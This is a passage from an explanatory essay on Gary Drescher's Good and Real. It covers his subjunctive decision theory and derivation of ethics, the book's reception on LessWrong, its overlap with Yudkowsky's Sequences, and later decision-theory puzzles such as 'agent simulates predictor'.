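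Drescher concedes in the talk that the argument assumes perfect rationality, and he knows of no entirely satisfactory treatment of people who fall short of it. He hopes that a weaker subjunctive relation between the players would still justify cooperating. *Notes on can you control the past* points out that the players need to share only a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind, so two people can settle a limited problem in the same way and have little else in common.

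The case for cooperating also depends on the payoffs. Let *a* be the probability that the other player would cooperate if you did, and *b* the probability that she would if you defected. With Drescher's payoffs, cooperating is better when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1/99, or about one percentage point. If mutual cooperation paid $60 each and mutual defection $40, with the other payoffs unchanged, *a* would have to exceed *b* by more than two-thirds. Drescher's example is unusually favorable to cooperation. Observing how often players make the same move would not be enough to find *a* and *b*, since the subjunctive relation is supposed to be narrower than correlation.

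### From cooperation to the Golden Rule

Drescher's last step is meant to cover situations where the person who needs help could not return it, as is often the case in everyday life. Suppose a stranger once stopped to help you when your car broke down, and you now pass another driver in the same trouble. Your decision corresponds to the one your helper faced. Drescher argues that you can have reason to stop for the sake of that earlier help, even though you have already received it and your helper will never know.

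In the talk he compares this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where people also act for the sake of something they already know they have. His ethics therefore depends on the hardest version of step 3. An evidentialist who takes one box only when it is opaque could still cooperate with a similar player whose move she doesn't know. But she would have no such reason to repay help she has already received, and neither would a person who has always been strong enough to do without it.

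Drescher sees a connection with Kant's categorical imperative, which in one form requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. He calls the motive "acausal self-interest". The choice can cause the agent to lose more than she gains, but her own goals still provide the reason for it. Clark points out that, unlike Kant, Drescher relies only on the physical world and the goal-seeking machines in it. Clark thinks Drescher has perhaps naturalized this basic ethical maxim, though he admits that the argument did not become intuitive to him on a first reading.

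Much of the argument depends on what counts as a similar situation. A rich landowner might decide that his choice corresponds only to the choices of other rich landowners, and that none of them will ever need his tenants' mercy. Drescher can answer that the landowner should consider what people in general would do if they held power over others, including people who might have held power over him. But Drescher needs a reason to draw the comparison that widely, and it has to come from the subjunctive relation rather than from a prior belief that tenants matter. Kant's followers face a similar problem when they decide how to describe the principle behind an act.

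Schwarz describes a case that shows how the reasoning can go wrong. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and used the same decision theory. If that theory ruled out having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory he should have children. Drescher's version of reciprocity seems to lead to the same conclusion, since the son would again be making a sacrifice for something he already has. A defender could accept the conclusion or deny that the two decisions are similar enough, but either reply needs the theory that Drescher has not supplied.

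Schwarz also offers a simpler explanation, that people cooperate because they care about each other. With Drescher's payoffs, a player who valued the other's money as much as her own would compare their combined winnings. If the other player cooperated, the total would be $198 if she cooperated and $100 if she defected. If the other defected, the total would be $100 if she cooperated and $2 if she defected. She would therefore cooperate either way, without departing from causal decision theory. Evolution could have produced such concern. This may well be the better explanation of much human kindness, but it gives people who don't already care about others no reason to be kind, and Drescher wanted to derive such a reason from facts about choice.

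Yudkowsky is sympathetic to the decision theory but doubtful about the ethics. After talking with Drescher at length, he wrote in the LessWrong thread that Drescher was trying to derive "way too much 'ought'" from TDT and even thought it yielded morality itself. The distinction matters because cooperation of this kind serves whatever goals the players already have, so two selfish or two cruel players would also have reason to cooperate.

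Yudkowsky regarded the subjunctive relation as partial progress toward a solution rather than something well defined, and was not sure that Drescher would disagree. Dai replied that Drescher had told him he now considered both the book's approach to decision theory and a newer "meta-circular" approach inadequate, and was starting again from a fresh perspective. According to Dai, Drescher thought that updateless decision theory, Dai's own proposal, was more promising, but was not convinced that it was the right approach either. Under that theory, one follows the policy that would have looked best before one learned one's situation, which gives a direct reason to leave the $1,000 behind even when the million is visible.

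## How was the book received, and how close is it to Yudkowsky's Sequences?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett endorsed *Good and Real* in a jacket blurb, which Clark reprints. He called the book "a breathtakingly original assault on all the Big Issues" and wrote that philosophers stuck in ruts often need a brilliant outsider to jolt them onto new ground. Dennett was well placed to judge the book because he had written at length on consciousness and free will, but he was not neutral. He led the center at Tufts where Drescher had been a visiting fellow, and the book defends views close to Dennett's.

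Clark's own review appeared in July 2006, two months after publication, and was nearly as warm. He found the writing lucid and often entertaining, and attributed the difficulty of some passages to the ideas. He expected specialists to be suspicious of an author who ranges so widely, though he thought Drescher had done the necessary research. He had struggled with the Newcomb argument himself and thought many non-specialists would have to reserve judgment. At the end he disclosed that Drescher considers himself an ally of naturalism and had spoken that June at the invitation of Clark's organization, the Center for Naturalism. In April 2009, McCluskey thought that Drescher came close to the right approach and reached the right conclusions, but by unconvincing reasoning.

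General web searches turn up no review of *Good and Real* in a scholarly journal, although a specialist index might list one. In *Recommended reading for new rationalists*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2009, Wei Dai reported few reviews and almost no citations in Google Scholar. It worried him that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists seemed to feel any need to rebut Drescher.

Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't concern me in even the tiniest, most infinitesimal amount". He promised to write some day about the virtue of *zs'hanh*, an invented word for contemptuous indifference to what others are doing. Dai replied that he had tried and failed to make sense of the subjunctive relation himself, so it was reasonable to check whether anyone else had succeeded. Dai's position seems stronger. Philosophers may have ignored the book because its decision theory is in the sixth chapter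 of a wide-ranging work by someone outside their profession, so their silence is poor evidence that Drescher is wrong. But it also means few experts had tested the subjunctive relation, the least precise idea in the book.

### A reputation on LessWrong

Carl Shulman (2009), a regular LessWrong contributor, published *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info* on the site on March 22. He thought that blog readers overestimate how much a blogger knows, because the blogger chooses topics he knows well. He compared this to a 1977 experiment in which psychologists randomly assigned people to ask or answer quiz questions. Observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, even though they knew the roles were random. Shulman thought Yudkowsky's readers were especially at risk, since Yudkowsky often passed on or reinvented existing ideas without saying where else they could be found.

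Shulman recommended reading independent work that overlapped with Yudkowsky's posts as a cure for hero worship. His first example was Drescher, who had covered much of their content, "mostly very well", in a book that came out in May 2006. Shulman compared the case to Wallace and Darwin on natural selection and to Leibniz and Newton on calculus.

Yudkowsky replied that he had been amazed at how far Drescher had gotten. He objected only to treating Drescher as typical of what philosophers can do, because Drescher was "an AI guy". "Drescher is not alternative mainstream philosophy," he wrote. "Drescher is alternative Yudkowsky." Shulman answered that his own example of a typical philosophical view had been Dennett's account of free will, and that it is useful to be reminded that even exceptional work is not quite unique.

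In the reading-list thread, the member who nominated the book said it covered more of the site's interests than any other book he knew. Another reader called it "practically Less Wrong in book form". A third had wondered, on finishing it, whether Drescher should sue the site's members for plagiarism or they should sue him. Yudkowsky complained that Drescher tried to get too much ethics out of decision theory, but called *Good and Real* "still the reductionist book for now".

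LessWrong's *Reductionism reading list* at first omitted the book. When a reader suggested it, the compiler replied, "Duh, Drescher! Added." The same reader had asked whether anyone besides Yudkowsky explained philosophical puzzles by the mental processes that produce them, or whether only LessWrong and AI researchers who take up philosophy did this. The compiler named several academics, including Dennett.

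Not everyone on LessWrong shared the enthusiasm. Dai wrote that he hadn't been particularly impressed with Drescher until they met in person. Another member had been meaning to read the book closely and review it, but didn't expect to ever have the time. Members seem to have recommended the book more often than they examined its arguments.

### The two bodies of work compared

Yudkowsky published most of his essays on Drescher's topics in 2008, about two years after the book.

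| Topic | Yudkowsky's main essays | Closeness to Drescher |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | *Dissolving the Question* (March 2008), *Possibility and Could-ness* (June 2008) | Very close |
| Mind | *Zombies! Zombies?* (April 2008) | Same conclusion, different argument |
| Quantum mechanics | A series from April to June 2008 | Same interpretation, different purpose |
| Time | *Timeless Physics* and *Timeless Causality* (May 2008) | Close, but Yudkowsky goes further |
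| Newcomb's problem | *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (January 2008), posts on TDT (2009) | Same answer, different theory |
| Ethics | *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008) | Far apart |

On free will, Drescher and Yudkowsky both hold that deliberation is a physical process and that determinism does not make it pointless. In his 2008 essay *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky asks readers to set aside whether people have free will and work out what happens in the mind to make the question seem so pressing. His own answer, given in June, is that an agent comparing several actions has to treat each as something it "could" do until it finishes comparing them, and that the feeling of an open future is what this process is like from the inside.

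Drescher's choice machine works in the same way, but Drescher is looking for the false step in the argument that a fixed future makes choice futile, while Yudkowsky is looking for the source of the intuition behind that argument. Either project could succeed even if the other failed. Yudkowsky's account does help Drescher answer an opponent who cites the feeling of having open alternatives as evidence against determinism, because it predicts that a deterministic chooser would have that feeling too.

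Their arguments about the mind also complement each other. Drescher builds a model of how a mechanism could come to regard its sensations as indescribable, and Yudkowsky offers nothing as detailed. He attacks the idea of a zombie, a being physically identical to a person but without any experience. A zombie's lips would move for the same physical reasons as a person's, so it would also insist that it was conscious. Whatever the zombie lacks therefore plays no part in causing anyone to talk about consciousness, which Yudkowsky finds absurd. David Chalmers, the philosopher who made the zombie argument famous, accepts that consequence and still thinks people are justified in believing they are conscious. Shulman recommended Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* to LessWrong readers as the best statement of the case against the site's reductionism.

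Drescher and Yudkowsky both accept Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and reject any special role for observers. Drescher needs it to answer people who say that physics has refuted determinism. Yudkowsky uses it to make a point about scientific method, arguing that physicists should already prefer a theory without collapse, before any experiment settles the matter, because it is simpler and fits the same data. If many-worlds turned out to be false, Yudkowsky would lose his main example of how good reasoning can get ahead of scientific consensus, but Drescher's account of choice would still hold in any universe that is deterministic enough.

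Both also deny that time flows. Drescher keeps time as a dimension, but in *Timeless Physics* Yudkowsky adopts a more radical proposal by the physicist Julian Barbour, who removes the time coordinate from the basic equations. Yudkowsky warns his readers that this is unproven and could be wrong. To explain how cause and effect could have a direction in a universe without time, he appeals to the pattern of correlations between states. Drescher also looks to such correlations for the difference between past and future.

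Yudkowsky and Drescher also agree that one should take only the larger box in Newcomb's problem, and both give great weight to the fact that people who do so end up richer. But in his reply to Shulman, Yudkowsky said that Drescher "doesn't seem to have invented quite the same decision theory I have". Yudkowsky bases his timeless decision theory on a shared computation, while Drescher has only an unfinished account of a subjunctive relation.

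### The disagreement about ethics

Shulman said that Drescher had anticipated Yudkowsky on topics "from timeless physics to Newcomb's problems to quantum mechanics". For ethics, he instead named the philosophers Don Loeb, Joshua Greene and David Hume as forerunners. Shulman described Yudkowsky's view as irrealist, meaning that there are no moral facts independent of what people value. Yudkowsky rejected the label. Another commenter noted that Greene puts less emphasis than Yudkowsky does on the possibility that people are wrong about what their own morality requires.

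Yudkowsky holds that "right" refers to a particular, very complicated standard that human values pick out. It includes happiness, fairness, freedom and much else. The standard stays fixed even if people change, so if someone altered everyone's brain to make them enjoy cruelty, cruelty would still be wrong. But he thinks no argument could make every possible mind care about this standard, and a mind that didn't care wouldn't necessarily be making an error in reasoning.

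Drescher tries to show that there would be such an error. His argument appeals only to an agent's own goals, so it should apply even to creatures with no human feelings. A thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (September 2008) illustrates the difference. Humans need a substance to cure a disease that is killing billions of people, and can get it only by working with an AI that cares only about paperclips and wants the substance to make them. Drescher and Yudkowsky could agree that if the two sides reason alike, each may do better by cooperating. Drescher would see the beginnings of ethics in the AI's choice. Yudkowsky would say that the AI has merely found a good way to get paperclips and is still indifferent to the people it helps to save.

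Yudkowsky can't give the AI any reason to spare people once it no longer benefits from cooperating. Drescher hopes to supply one, but he then has to explain why it is wrong to hurt someone whose position is unlike any the agent could have been in. Yudkowsky doesn't have this problem, because he can say that people's values forbid it.

The Sequences also cover much that Drescher leaves out. The summary of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, their 2015 book edition, distinguishes epistemic rationality (finding out what is true) from instrumental rationality (making the world more as one would like it to be). Many of Yudkowsky's essays cover the biases that hinder both, and others cover probability, language and evolution. "Less Wrong in book form" is a fair description of Drescher's philosophy, but he says little about how to avoid everyday errors of judgment.

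### Did they reach their views independently?

Drescher can't have taken anything from the Sequences, because his book came out before Yudkowsky began writing them. Drescher could have influenced Yudkowsky. In March 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that someone had pointed him to Drescher as a similar writer. He had read the introduction, then put the book aside until he finished his own essays on free will, because he thought the two of them should write independently and combine the results later. He still hadn't finished the book when he wrote this.

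This account rests only on Yudkowsky's word, but the dates fit it reasonably well. By the time he finished writing about free will in June 2008, he had published nearly all of his essays on quantum mechanics, time and the mind, as well as his first on Newcomb's problem. His essays on ethics resemble the book least, and he wrote most of them afterward, when he no longer had this reason to avoid it. Still, he had read the introduction, so he knew the book's plan even if he had not read its arguments.

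The case that Yudkowsky developed his ideas independently of Drescher is weakest for timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky had a decision theory of his own by March 2009, when he compared it with Drescher's, but he did not describe its main ingredients on LessWrong until that August, after he had read at least part of the book. Still, the differences between the two theories suggest that he did not borrow his central idea from Drescher.

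Even if neither man influenced the other, they had learned from some of the same people. Both accepted Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics and held a view of free will much like Dennett's. According to McCluskey, Drescher set out to give Hofstadter's idea of superrationality better support, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged the same idea as an informal forerunner of TDT. Both also came to philosophy from artificial intelligence, where it is natural to ask what program would produce a given belief.

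This affects how much weight a reader should give to their agreement, since two people who learned from the same sources can make the same mistake without copying each other. Some of the overlap is also unremarkable because many philosophers share these views. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 59% accepted or leaned toward the view that free will is compatible with determinism, and 56% favored physicalism about the mind. The more striking overlap is that both men took one box in Newcomb's problem, a minority choice in that survey, and went on to look for a non-causal link between a choice and a prediction. But Hofstadter had already argued along similar lines for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in the 1980s.

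In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser (2012) extended Shulman's point to academic work in general. He thought that Yudkowsky's sparse citations hid how closely he agreed with earlier scholars, and that some readers would think the Sequences more original than they are. Yudkowsky objected strongly, arguing that finding a similar conclusion in the literature does not show that anyone had already worked out the same arguments. But he named Drescher, along with himself, as someone who practiced the method of dissolving philosophical questions, and said that *Good and Real* demonstrates it in detail.

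### Later work on decision theory

Drescher's influence is easiest to trace in decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list *Good and Real* among earlier works that explored similar ideas, along with works by Wei Dai and the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. They do not present their theory as a development of Drescher's.

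He also contributed directly by proposing a new version of Newcomb's problem, now known as "agent simulates predictor", to a mailing list on decision theory in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev, another member of the list, published it on LessWrong the following year with Drescher's permission. In this version the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, and uses it to simulate the predictor and find out what it has done. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so it relies on general knowledge of how the agent makes decisions.

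The puzzle challenges Dai's updateless decision theory. Once the agent has worked out what the predictor did, it treats the contents of the larger box as independent of its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because it knows how the agent reasons, and it leaves the larger box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A one-boxer too weak to simulate the predictor could have had $1 million, so the extra computing power costs the agent $999,000.
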